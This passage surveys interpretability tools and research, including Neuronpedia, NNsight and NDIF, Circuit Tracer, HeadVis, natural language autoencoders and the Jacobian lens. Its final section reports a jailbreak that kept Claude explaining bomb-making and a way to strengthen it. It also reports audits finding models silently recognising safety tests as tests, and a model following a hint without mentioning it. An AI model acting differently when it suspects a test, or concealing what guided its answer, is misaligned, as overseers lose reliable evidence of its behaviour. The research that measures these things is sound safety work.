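Neuronpedia sometimes labels a feature without showing the texts that activate it. One Gemma Scope 2 feature is labeled "documentation links and related topics". According to its dashboard, the feature is active on 0.006 percent of tokens, or about one in 17,000, but a copy of the page shows no example texts. Visitors can see that the feature makes words such as "Introduction" and "Installation" more likely, which loosely fits the label, but they cannot check what activates it without running a test. The page may have been unfinished, since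 the data for Gemma Scope 2 arrived in stages.

Neuronpedia adopted OpenAI's method of scoring explanations, which is meant to expose bad ones but can miss them. A language model is given an explanation and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token of some texts. The score depends on how well the predictions match the real values. Suppose a feature responds to "cat" only after a colour, and the texts contain "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The explanation "the word cat" predicts all three responses correctly because the texts include no cat without a colour. In the Neuronpedia game, such an explanation often scored higher than the more accurate one. The comparison between the players and GPT-4 relied on the same kind of scoring, so it is rather weak evidence that the players understood the neurons better.

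The choice of text can also mislead. Lin and colleagues describe an OpenAI model trained only on Python code. The usual explainer gave its neurons labels such as "snippets of code", which was true of everything the model had read. The researchers then wrote an explainer for Python, which gave the same neurons more specific labels, such as "for loop and its iterable". The examples were also hard to interpret at first, because ordinary Python files contain comments and names with words that the model had never learned. Replacing these words made the dashboards clearer.

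To address these problems, Neuronpedia shows competing explanations side by side and lets users test a feature on any text. In November 2025 it also replaced many of the Gemma Scope labels, using a newer explainer that its developers had tried on several models, layers and SAE sizes.

EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open pipeline that writes explanations of features, and five new ways to score them. In an accompanying post, EleutherAI reports that explanations by language models resemble those by people, and that open models write somewhat worse explanations than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. At Llama's price, new explanations for all of Gemma Scope 2 would cost roughly $55,000, so a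 funded group could now realistically redo them when a better method appears.

Neurons with several unrelated meanings need a different approach, because a single sentence will either omit some meanings or be too vague to be useful. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the work among several language-model agents. The first proposes broad explanations from the strongest examples, and the others refine them. Neuronpedia now has 8.6 million neurons, so this old problem again affects a large part of the site.

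## From 2024: NNsight and a shared remote service

By mid-2024, university researchers had public tools for patching, steering and training SAEs, but they had to run the models themselves. Studying Llama 3.1 405B required more than 800 GB of GPU memory and code that could handle a model split across many GPUs. To avoid both requirements, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, most of them at Northeastern University, proposed a library and a public service in July 2024. The library, NNsight, is for writing experiments. The service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), keeps large open-weight models loaded and runs those experiments on them. The US National Science Foundation supports both.

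The team included David Bau, the developer of baukit. They had concluded from a survey of 184 studies that most interpretability research used models far weaker than the best available. They wanted researchers to be able to write any experiment possible in PyTorch without also writing the code that runs a large model. They also wanted many users to share one loaded copy of a model safely.

### Writing an experiment

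In the 2026 version of NNsight, the experiment that moves "Japan" into the place of "France" looks like this:

```python
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace("The capital of Japan is"):
    japan = model.transformer.h[8].output[:, 3].save()

with model.trace("The capital of France is"):
    model.transformer.h[8].output[:, 3] = japan
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
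```

Each `with` line opens a tracing block. Inside it, the researcher reads and changes activations as if they were ordinary variables, without writing a hook function. NNsight attaches the PyTorch hooks and removes them after the run. It keeps only the values the researcher marks with `.save()`. The module names are Hugging Face's own, so this code works for GPT-2 but not for Llama.

With `remote=True` in the `trace` calls, the experiment runs on NDIF instead. The researcher's computer then needs only a "meta" version of the model, which contains the modules and the shapes of their weights but not the weights. A laptop can hold the meta version of a model with 405 billion parameters. Researchers can develop an experiment on a small model locally, then run nearly the same code on a large one remotely.

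The experiment as written would, if run remotely, send the activation for "Japan" to the researcher and then back to the server. A `session` block avoids this by combining several runs in one request, so later runs can use values from earlier ones without transferring them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also show how to use a session to train a small add-on to a model, with the whole training loop running on the server.

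### The intervention graph

In the tracing block of 2024, when a researcher wrote `.output`, NNsight supplied a placeholder and recorded all operations on it instead of running them immediately. At the end of the block, NNsight had a complete description of the experiment, which the paper calls an intervention graph. It could run this graph locally, or convert it to JSON, a common text format, and send it to a server.

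The formal definition starts with the model. Its computation is a graph C = (V, A, E), in which the variable nodes V are values and the apply nodes A are operations, which in NNsight are PyTorch modules. The edges E run from values to the operations that use them, and from operations to the values they produce. An edit by the researcher is a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of edges connect it to the model:

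- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, take a value from the model to an operation in the edit.
- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, take a value from the edit to an operation in the model.

The paper's example is the "truth" and "lie" experiment described earlier, which changes three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. In NNsight it takes three lines instead of six, and they produce the following graph:

1. A getter takes the neurons' activations, just before the module `down_proj` turns them into the MLP's output.
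2. An operation in the edit sets neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 to 10 at the last token.
3. A setter passes the changed activations to `down_proj`, and the model continues from there.
4. Another getter takes the model's final output, and a save operation keeps it for the researcher.

An edit must not create a cycle. Suppose a researcher wants to change the input of layer 5 using the output of layer 20 from the same run. Layer 5 would have to wait for layer 20, which cannot finish until layer 5 has run. For a getter from v to a′ and a setter from v′ to a, no path may lead from a back to v, or from v′ back to a′. In the `down_proj` example, v is the activations that enter the module and a is the module itself. No path leads from the module back to its own input, so the edit is valid.

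The rule applies only within a single edit. The example can change layer 16 and also read the final output, which depends on layer 16, because the saved output doesn't feed back into the model. A researcher who wants to use a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 can run the model twice, saving the value in the first run and using it in the second.

A graph has several advantages over a hook function. NNsight can delete each intermediate value as soon as no remaining operation needs it. It can also test the graph on fake tensors, which have shapes but no contents, to catch shape mismatches before sending anything. Researchers can store the graph and rerun it later. And since a graph lists its operations, a server can in principle inspect an experiment before running it.

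### On the server

NDIF's front end queues the request and passes it to the machines that hold the model. If tensor parallelism splits the model across several GPUs, every GPU process receives the complete intervention graph. When the run reaches an activation that the graph uses, the processes gather its parts into a full tensor, apply the edit and split the result again. One process then sends the saved values to storage, and NNsight downloads them to the researcher's computer.

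The researcher therefore always works with complete activations and can select neuron 394 by its number, regardless of which GPU holds it. Gathering activations takes time, as Choi and colleagues had found with FlexModel, but NDIF gathers only the activations that an experiment uses.

In the system described in the paper, users shared a model that was already loaded, but each request had its own forward pass and waited for those ahead of it. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 users who each requested one layer's output from Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts of up to 24 tokens. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. If each request takes half a second, the last of 100 simultaneous users waits about 50 seconds. Long experiments in the queue could make the wait far longer. The team planned to batch requests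 from several users so that one forward pass could serve them all.

### Speed compared with other libraries

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared four libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs. They timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples of indirect object identification, the "Mary and John" task that OpenAI had used to demonstrate Transformer Debugger. The times below are in seconds.

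| Library | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Gemma 7B | Loading Llama 3.1 8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Gemma 7B | Patching Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.1 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 9.0 | 21.6 | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| NNsight | 3.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

The patching times for Gemma and Llama hardly differ, and TransformerLens is slightly faster. On GPT-2 XL, however, TransformerLens took almost three times as long as the others, and the paper doesn't explain why. It also took about three times as long to load the models, which Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think is probably because it converts the weights to its own format. The test predates TransformerLens 3.0, which keeps the original weights by default, so the loading times may no longer apply.

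The team concluded that researchers with their own hardware should choose a library by its features and ease of use. This seems right for models that fit on one machine, since a 15-second difference in loading time is a nuisance but doesn't limit which experiments a group can do.

### When remote execution saves time

The next test compared NDIF with running NNsight locally on the same kind of hardware. The models were from Meta's OPT family and ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows the number of consecutive patches after which the local machine becomes faster overall.

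| OPT model | Set-up, local | Set-up, NDIF | One patch, local | One patch, NDIF | Patches before local is faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 1.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.07 s | 0.63 s | 2 |
| 2.7B | 1.9 s | 0.4 s | 0.12 s | 0.49 s | 5 |
| 6.7B | 3.5 s | 0.3 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s | 11 |
| 13B | 6.0 s | 0.4 s | 0.43 s | 0.77 s | 17 |
| 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s | 28 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that NDIF saves time for models with about 3 billion parameters or more. The saving comes entirely from not having to load the model, since the patch itself was slower on NDIF at every size. Loading the 66-billion-parameter model locally and applying one patch takes 25.6 seconds, while applying one patch on NDIF takes 3.2 seconds. But each patch takes 0.85 seconds longer on NDIF, so the roughly 23 seconds saved by not loading the model are gone after 28 patches.

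Many experiments need more patches than that. The search through 32 layers and six tokens described at the beginning needs 192 patches. With the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 192 separate requests would take about 106 seconds on NDIF and 53 seconds locally. Much of NDIF's extra time comes from communication, so putting the runs in one session should reduce it.

These comparisons assume that the researcher already has a machine with several H100s. A group without one has no local option, so a half-second delay matters little. Waiting for other users could matter more, but this test did not include a busy queue.

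### Why Petals is slower for interventions

Petals, a public system from 2023, also lets people use models too large for their own computers. Volunteers each run some of the model's layers, and a user's activations travel from one computer to the next. Researchers can intervene at a layer by receiving its activations, changing them on their own machine and sending them back. Strangers can share the model fairly safely because each user's code stays on that user's computer.

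Interventions are slow when activations have to be sent over a network to be changed and then sent back. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each and a residual stream of width 4,096, the activations at one layer total about 5.2 MB. At the 60 MB per second of the connection in the team's test, sending them takes almost 0.09 seconds each way. An experiment that changes ten layers in one run needs ten round trips. NDIF makes the changes where the model runs and can calculate the logit difference there too, so it has to return only 32 numbers, one per prompt.

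Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed NDIF and Petals on a server with one GPU. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was much faster at patching. If anything, this set-up favoured Petals, because a real Petals network also has to move activations between volunteers' computers.

### Sharing with colleagues and sharing with strangers

Several users can share a Garçon server, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that Garçon cannot be shared safely because it runs arbitrary code, but they are wrong to conclude that each user needs a separate copy of the model. They therefore exaggerate how much computing power NDIF saves compared with Garçon. Both systems seem to have shared models in much the same way, by processing requests one at a time.

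The safety concern is still valid, but its importance depends on who the users are. A Garçon probe could overwrite the model's weights, look for another user's data or delete files. Colleagues have little reason to do this on purpose, but a bug could have the same effect. If it changed the weights, everyone else on that server might get wrong results until someone restarted the server. The operators of a public service also have to expect some careless users and a few hostile ones.

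NDIF's server never had to run a stranger's Python program, because the intervention graph consisted of operations that NNsight knew, such as adding or multiplying tensors. Users worked with a copy of the parameters, so they could not damage the shared ones, and they could use only models they had permission to access on Hugging Face. A valid graph could still require far too much memory, but it had no obvious way to read files on the server.

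#### NNsight now runs Python code

Current versions of NNsight work differently. The package page for *nnsight* 0.8.4, from November 2026, describes ordinary Python that runs interleaved with the model's forward pass, and doesn't mention an intervention graph. NNsight extracts the code from the tracing block and runs it in a separate thread. When the code needs the output of layer 8, the thread pauses until the model has computed it. A hook then passes the real tensor to the code, and the forward pass pauses until the code needs another value or finishes.

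The new version of NNsight makes experiments easier to write. The 2024 paper's examples use NNsight's own commands to loop over data and print a value, because the values did not exist while NNsight was building the graph. Now a researcher can use an ordinary `if` to steer the model only when an activation is above a threshold. They can also read values from inside a module through `.source`, which ordinary hooks do not allow.

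But the code now has to request activations in the order the model computes them. If it requests layer 20 and then layer 5, layer 5 has already run by the time of the second request. The old version could handle requests in any order because it had the whole graph before the model started.

For remote experiments, NNsight used to send the researcher's code to the server as bytecode, the form Python translates a program into before running it. Version 0.5.16, prepared in January 2026, switched to source code so that the researcher and the server could use different versions of Python. This change brought NNsight closer to Garçon, which also sends Python functions to a server.

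The paper's safety argument therefore no longer applies to the current software. NDIF can still protect its users, for instance by limiting which modules the code may import, blocking access to files and the network, and stopping programs that use too much memory. But the code needs direct access to the model's activations, so it is hard to isolate completely from the program that runs the model. Neither the package page nor NDIF's guide for new users describes such protections. Anyone planning to put confidential prompts or an unpublished model on a shared server has reason to ask about them first.

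### NDIF in 2026

NDIF runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, using nodes with H200 and A40 GPUs. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone need at least six. The service is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded hardware is limited to people in research and education who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. They register through CILogin, which lets researchers sign in with their university accounts. However, NDIF's *Get Started* describes all the models as open for public use and mentions only a free API key, so researchers abroad may need to confirm their eligibility before planning a project around the service.

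The hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can have other models loaded on demand, including checkpoints. These are copies of a model saved during training, and they are useful for studying how a feature or skill develops.

In June 2026, NDIF apparently marked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and the 405B model as "warm", which presumably means that users of the 405B model have to wait for it to load. That wait would offset some of the time NDIF saved in the benchmark, where the models were already in memory.

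People who would rather not write code can use Workbench, a website for running experiments on NDIF's models. Groups outside the United States can install NNsight, and NDIF's server software is public, so a university or a national computing centre could set up its own service. It would need its own GPUs and someone to maintain the system.

By April 2026, NDIF listed 32 papers that had used its service or software. The list shows that researchers have found these tools useful beyond the original team's benchmarks, but not how many of them studied models they couldn't have run themselves. Researchers also can't use NDIF to study models whose weights are secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to their own models without revealing the weights, and encourage them to do so.

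### nnterp: one set of names for NNsight

Because NNsight uses Hugging Face's original model code, researchers have to deal with module names that differ between models. Dumas's (2025) small library, nnterp, gives the modules standard names. In every supported model, `model.layers_output[5]` is the residual stream after layer 5, and the inputs and outputs of the attention modules and MLPs have similar names. The original names still work, so researchers can use NNsight directly for anything nnterp doesn't cover.

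The library also guards against changes in Hugging Face's code. Llama layers used to return a tuple (a fixed-length Python list) with the activations as its first item. Since version 4.54 of Transformers, Llama and Qwen layers have returned the activations directly. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

Suppose a researcher steers 32 prompts at once with this line:

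```python
layer.output[0][:] += v
```

In the old version, `output[0]` contains the activations for all 32 prompts, and the line adds the vector v to each of them. In the new version, `output[0]` contains only the first prompt's activations. The program runs without an error but leaves the other 31 prompts unchanged, so the average effect of steering appears to be about a thirty-second of its real size, and the researcher might conclude that the vector hardly works. The patching example for Llama 3.1 8B in the NNsight paper would stop with an error, because it uses one more index than the new format has.

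With nnterp, `layers_output` always returns the activations themselves, whichever format the model uses. The library also runs some quick tests whenever it loads a model:

- The outputs of the modules have the expected shapes.
- The attention probabilities for each token add up to 1.
- Changing an activation changes the model's output.
- Skipping layers does not disturb the order of the computation.

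According to Dumas, these tests caught the change in Transformers on the day it appeared. He describes them as sanity checks and warns that subtle bugs could get through. Someone with an unusual model can supply its module names and run the same tests on it.

Access to attention probabilities is the least reliable part of nnterp. Fast implementations of attention never store these probabilities, so nnterp has to switch to a slower one and read a variable inside the attention code. If Hugging Face renames that variable, the access breaks. In November 2025, access didn't yet work for four of the 26 model classes that Dumas listed, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

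Dumas contrasted nnterp with TransformerLens, which at the time rewrote every model. Five months later, TransformerLens 3.0 also switched to the models' original code, with uniform names on top. TransformerLens now covers far more architectures than nnterp, for which Dumas lists 16 families in one place and 21 in another. The main reason to choose nnterp is now its connection to NNsight. nnterp includes ready-made functions for steering, for decoding each layer's activations into words, and for patching activations from one prompt into another.

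In 2025, support for NDIF was still on Dumas's list of future work. By October 2026, Dumas was inviting contributions for several other missing functions, such as simpler access to gradients and to each attention head's query, key and value vectors. Researchers who need these values have to use NNsight directly, with the model's original names.

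## From 2025: what the laboratories released and what they kept

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for following a language model's computation from the prompt to the answer. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model whose weights are secret. On 29 May, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version of the tools for open-weight models.

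Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library, Circuit Tracer, through the Anthropic Fellows program. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic mentored them. Decode Research added an interface to Neuronpedia, where anyone can enter a prompt, generate an attribution graph, label its parts and share it. The first examples used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, the team used transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope.

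### How Circuit Tracer builds a graph

With a transcoder to imitate the MLP in every layer, Circuit Tracer works as follows:

1. It runs the prompt and records which features are active at each token. It also records the errors, meaning the parts of each MLP's output that the transcoder misses.
2. It treats the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps as constants, with the values they had on this prompt.
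3. It calculates how much each feature, error and input token contributed directly to every later feature and to the logits of the most likely next tokens.
4. It removes the parts with little influence on the output, because the full graph is far too large to read.

The second step makes the third possible. Once the attention patterns and scaling factors are constants, the path from one transcoder's output to another's input involves only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The input z that a feature t receives is then a simple sum:

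z_t = Σ_s a_s w_st + b_t

Here a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, w_st is the effect of one unit of s on t, and b_t is a constant. Errors and input tokens enter the sum in the same way. Each product a_s w_st is the weight of an arrow in the graph. In a hypothetical example, a feature for Texas has an activation of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so the arrow between them has a weight of 2. If a feature for capitals adds 1.2 and the errors add 0.3, Texas supplies more than half of the total. The weights apply only to this prompt because another prompt would produce different attention patterns.

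Ameisen works through the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*, an interview from the weeks around the release. To answer with the next token, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one forward pass. In the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals and promote "Austin".

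A model that had memorised the sentence could complete it without features for Texas. But the Texas features could be a by-product with no effect on the answer, so the researchers replaced them with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Circuit Tracer's users can run similar tests on Gemma or Llama by changing a feature's value and comparing the outputs. This test confirms only one step, so every other arrow that matters to an explanation must be tested separately. Ameisen also acknowledges that the replacement layers capture only part of the model's computation.

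The internal and public methods differed mainly in their transcoders. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Each Gemma Scope transcoder covers a single layer. If a model strengthens its representation of Texas over ten layers, a graph built from single-layer transcoders may contain a chain of ten similar features, while a graph built from a cross-layer transcoder might contain only one.

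The public transcoders for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total, so Anthropic had roughly 70 times as many. The models also differ, so the ratio is weak evidence of how the graphs compare in quality. Circuit Tracer also accepts cross-layer transcoders, so a group that can afford to train a large one can use it with the public code.

Other groups have extended the method. According to Lin and colleagues, Hanna and Zheng Zhao added support for Meta's TopK transcoders. OpenMOSS, another research group, worked on attention, which Circuit Tracer treats as fixed. Circuit Tracer's graphs can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". OpenMOSS trained sparse features for attention as well, and its graphs list the pairs of features that led one token to attend to another. Neuronpedia has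 offered these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B since April 2026.

### HeadVis

Anthropic's next public tool, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), also dealt with attention. It is an interactive display of what individual attention heads do across a large body of text. A list of strongly activating texts describes a neuron fairly well because a neuron has one value per token, whereas an attention head connects pairs of tokens. For each token, called the query, the head assigns a weight to every earlier token, called a key, and then copies information from the keys according to those weights.

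A researcher starts with a scatter plot of all the attention heads, arranged by measures such as the induction score. Induction heads help a model repeat text. If "Glenea" came before "anticepunctata" earlier in the text, the head attends to "anticepunctata" when "Glenea" appears again. After choosing a head, the researcher sees sample texts and can hover over a token to see where the head attended.

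One head that scored highly on induction did something less literal. In a poem, it looked from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. To find out why, Luger and colleagues broke the attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Leaving out normalisation and constant factors, the calculation is

score = Σ_m Σ_n a_m b_n (q_m · k_n)

where a_m and b_n are the activations of features at the query and the key. The vectors q_m and k_n are the directions of those features after the head's query and key weights have transformed them. The largest contribution came from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was matching rhymes.

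The tool was less conclusive for other heads. One seemed to attend between places, but the researchers could not find a rule in the sample texts, so they tried sentences of their own. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. They then wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city in each. In 98 percent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. But many of the ordinary texts that activated this head did not clearly fit the pattern, and Luger and colleagues think they found only part of what it does.

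The functions missing from the public release include typing in one's own sentences and ranking all heads by how strongly they connect two chosen tokens. The team had used that ranking to find an earlier head that supplied information to this one. Anthropic released the working front end and a specification of the data it needs. The *headvis* README describes the data pipeline and the server as skeletons for users to complete with Claude's help. It calls the repository a reference implementation that Anthropic does not maintain, and says that the company accepts no contributions and promises no fixes, even for security problems.

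The feature calculations also need a trained set of sparse features. Anthropic's researchers had 10 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from a multi-layer relative of the SAE. The README refers people without such a set to SAELens.

Anthropic put a selection of attention heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku and all the heads of Gemma 3 1B online for visitors to browse. Five weeks later Neuronpedia had extended HeadVis to 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) also announced downloads of the underlying data, so researchers can search the measurements with their own programs. By 10 July users could enter their own text on Neuronpedia.

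The July update also corrected an error. Lin and Chanin had counted 192 heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B, eight in each of 24 layers. But only every fourth layer in this model family uses full attention, so the model has 48 full-attention heads, and Neuronpedia had assigned them to the wrong layers. Anyone who used a layer number from the June pages in an experiment on this model might have studied the wrong layer.

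### Natural language autoencoders

SAEs and attribution graphs produce results that a trained person has to interpret. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the method on 7 May, three days after HeadVis. It uses three copies of one language model:

1. The target model processes the text under study and supplies an activation, h.
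2. The verbaliser receives h and writes an explanation of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces a new activation, ĥ.

Training rewards the second and third copies when ĥ is close to h. The explanation therefore has to contain enough information to recover the activation. Training doesn't require examples of correct explanations, which nobody could write because nobody knows exactly what an activation represents.

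An explanation that allows a good reconstruction can convey the general subject and still include an invented detail. In one example from Anthropic, an NLA explanation included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A reader can catch this mistake by checking the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. The company's researchers look for themes that recur across explanations and try to confirm them by other methods.

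Anthropic released training code and trained NLAs for several open-weight models. The Hugging Face collection, kitft's *NLA Models*, covers models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The NLA for Qwen2.5 7B has an Apache licence, and its fine-tuning data came from two public datasets, according to kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. Outsiders therefore have almost everything they need to repeat the work on these models.

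They also need a lot of memory. Explaining activations from Llama 3.3 70B requires the target model and the verbaliser, each with about 140 GB of weights at 2 bytes per value. Checking the explanations also requires the reconstructor, whose 47 billion parameters take up another 94 GB. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every activation. Anthropic considers this too computationally intensive for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

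Neuronpedia hosts the NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so users don't need the hardware to run them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives a default limit of 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens. At that rate, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours. Each NLA reads only one layer, which is layer 41 in Gemma and layer 53 in Llama.

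Smaller versions appeared quickly. Caleb DeLeeuw trained early NLAs for Gemma 4 E2B on a consumer GPU with 4 GB of memory. Andy Xu made one for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Lin and Chanin found that it worked surprisingly well for simple concepts. They could not reproduce more complex findings with it, such as a model planning its rhymes, and asked readers to report any success.

### The Jacobian lens

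The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic released on 6 July 2026, produces single words instead of paragraphs and costs much less. It is a refinement of the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's residual stream as if it were the last. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because a model may represent the same concept differently there. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with one matrix per layer:

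J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The fraction describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t affects the final residual stream at the same token or a later one, t′. E stands for the average over tokens and over 1,000 prompts. In a single prompt, the effect of a concept depends heavily on how the model is using it there. Averaging leaves the general tendency of an activation to make the model mention something, now or later. The software then translates an activation h into scores for the whole vocabulary:

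lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the model's unembedding matrix. If J_ℓ leaves h unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary logit lens.

In Neuronpedia's demonstration, a Qwen model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spiders" is at the top of the lens's list before the model answers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens can miss the many concepts that have no token of their own, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

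A lens is small enough to share easily. For Llama 3.1 8B, it consists of 32 matrices with 4,096 × 4,096 entries each, which take up about 1.1 GB in total at 2 bytes per entry. Calculating them requires 4,096 backward passes per prompt, or about 4.1 million for 1,000 prompts.

Far fewer prompts may be enough. Anthropic sent an outside researcher an advance draft of the work to review. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. According to the paper's own tests, ten prompts are almost as good as 1,000. The reviewer also tried a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, where running four prompts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The results looked reasonable, but the reviewer did not check them thoroughly.

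The reviewer recommends using the lens to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour rather than to confirm them, and expects many false positives. A commenter on the review tested whether the lens could detect cases where Qwen2.5 7B followed a hint without mentioning it. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method that only counts words, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance. The lens did not produce the expected false alarms on control texts. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, another researcher reported failing to replicate the results after carefully checking the code. GPT-2 may be too small to show the effects, so this failure is weaker evidence against the lens than a failure on a large model would be.

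Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *Welcome to the J-Space* that Neuronpedia had gone from two models to twelve within four days of the launch. They also released downloadable lenses for 36 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The README of Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* carries the same notice as HeadVis, stating that the code is a reference implementation that is not maintained and does not accept outside contributions. Further development has moved to the public project, and in October Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced an improved version called J++ Lens.

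### OpenAI's weight-sparse model

In November 2025, OpenAI published work in which Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, rather than trying to interpret a finished model. Each neuron in these transformers has few connections, so a person can trace them without a transcoder.

In April 2026 Neuronpedia and OpenAI released a viewer for one of these models, which completes Python code. The user selects an MLP neuron and sees which entries of the residual stream it reads and writes, and which other neurons use the same entries. Negative activations are meaningful in this model, so each dashboard has separate examples for positive and negative activations. One neuron is strongly positive on the keyword `for` and strongly negative on the function `sorted`. The viewer covers only the MLPs. Lin and colleagues warned that nobody had fully validated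 it for research.

Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim have since examined individual weights on their own site, Weightpedia. They set one weight to zero, measure how much the model's predictions change on many texts, and try to state a rule for when the weight matters that is precise enough to write as a short Python function. Finding such rules would be hopeless in an ordinary model, which has billions of weights, most of which affect nearly every input a little.

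The release gives outsiders the model that OpenAI's researchers studied, whereas none of Anthropic's releases includes the model its own researchers studied. But OpenAI's model was built for research and can do little besides simple Python, and being able to interpret it does not help outsiders interpret the models that OpenAI sells.

### How long outsiders waited

The published dates allow a rough comparison. The laboratory was using the method by the date in the second column and may have started much earlier.

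| Release | Internal use | Publication | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Tracer | by March 2025 | March 2025 | 29 May 2025 |
| Weight-sparse model | by November 2025 | November 2025 | viewer on 21 April 2026 |
| HeadVis | by May 2026 | 4 May 2026 | two demonstrations the same day; 37 models on 9 June |
| NLAs | by February 2026 | 7 May 2026 | same day |
| Jacobian lens | by late May 2026 | 6 July 2026 | same day; 12 models by 10 July |

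Anthropic's delay between publishing a paper and releasing the public tool fell from two months to zero, but it still had methods for weeks or months before publishing them. It used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing that model in February 2026, at least three months before outsiders got the method. The gap was at least five weeks for the Jacobian lens, since Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they were already discussing the findings with Lindsey at the end of May.

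A release date can be misleading. The HeadVis front end was public on 4 May, but people without the skill or time to finish the server had to wait until July to test their own sentences on Neuronpedia.

### What stayed inside

Anthropic uses these methods on Claude, and outsiders use them on Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Anthropic has not released the cross-layer transcoder and the 10 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, or the NLAs for its newer models. Outsiders can view finished results for Claude, such as the selected heads in HeadVis, but cannot run the tools on Claude with a new prompt.

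The purpose of the internal work has also shifted. In 2025 Ameisen described interpretability as long-term research, used mainly to investigate particular behaviours. One example was Claude's response to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The graph suggested that Claude kept explaining how to make a bomb partly because it had to finish its sentence before it could refuse. The researchers predicted that the jailbreak would work better if they stopped the sentence from ending, and it did. Anthropic writes on its current team page that it increasingly applies its methods to real models to detect unsafe or dishonest behaviour.

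Anthropic used NLAs in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, partly to find out whether the models recognised safety tests as tests. If they did, good behaviour in a test would be weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In a test of destructive actions during programming, 16 percent of the NLA explanations showed signs of this recognition, although the model never mentioned it in its output. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, such signs appeared for 26 percent of the problems. In real conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training, the figure was below 1 percent.

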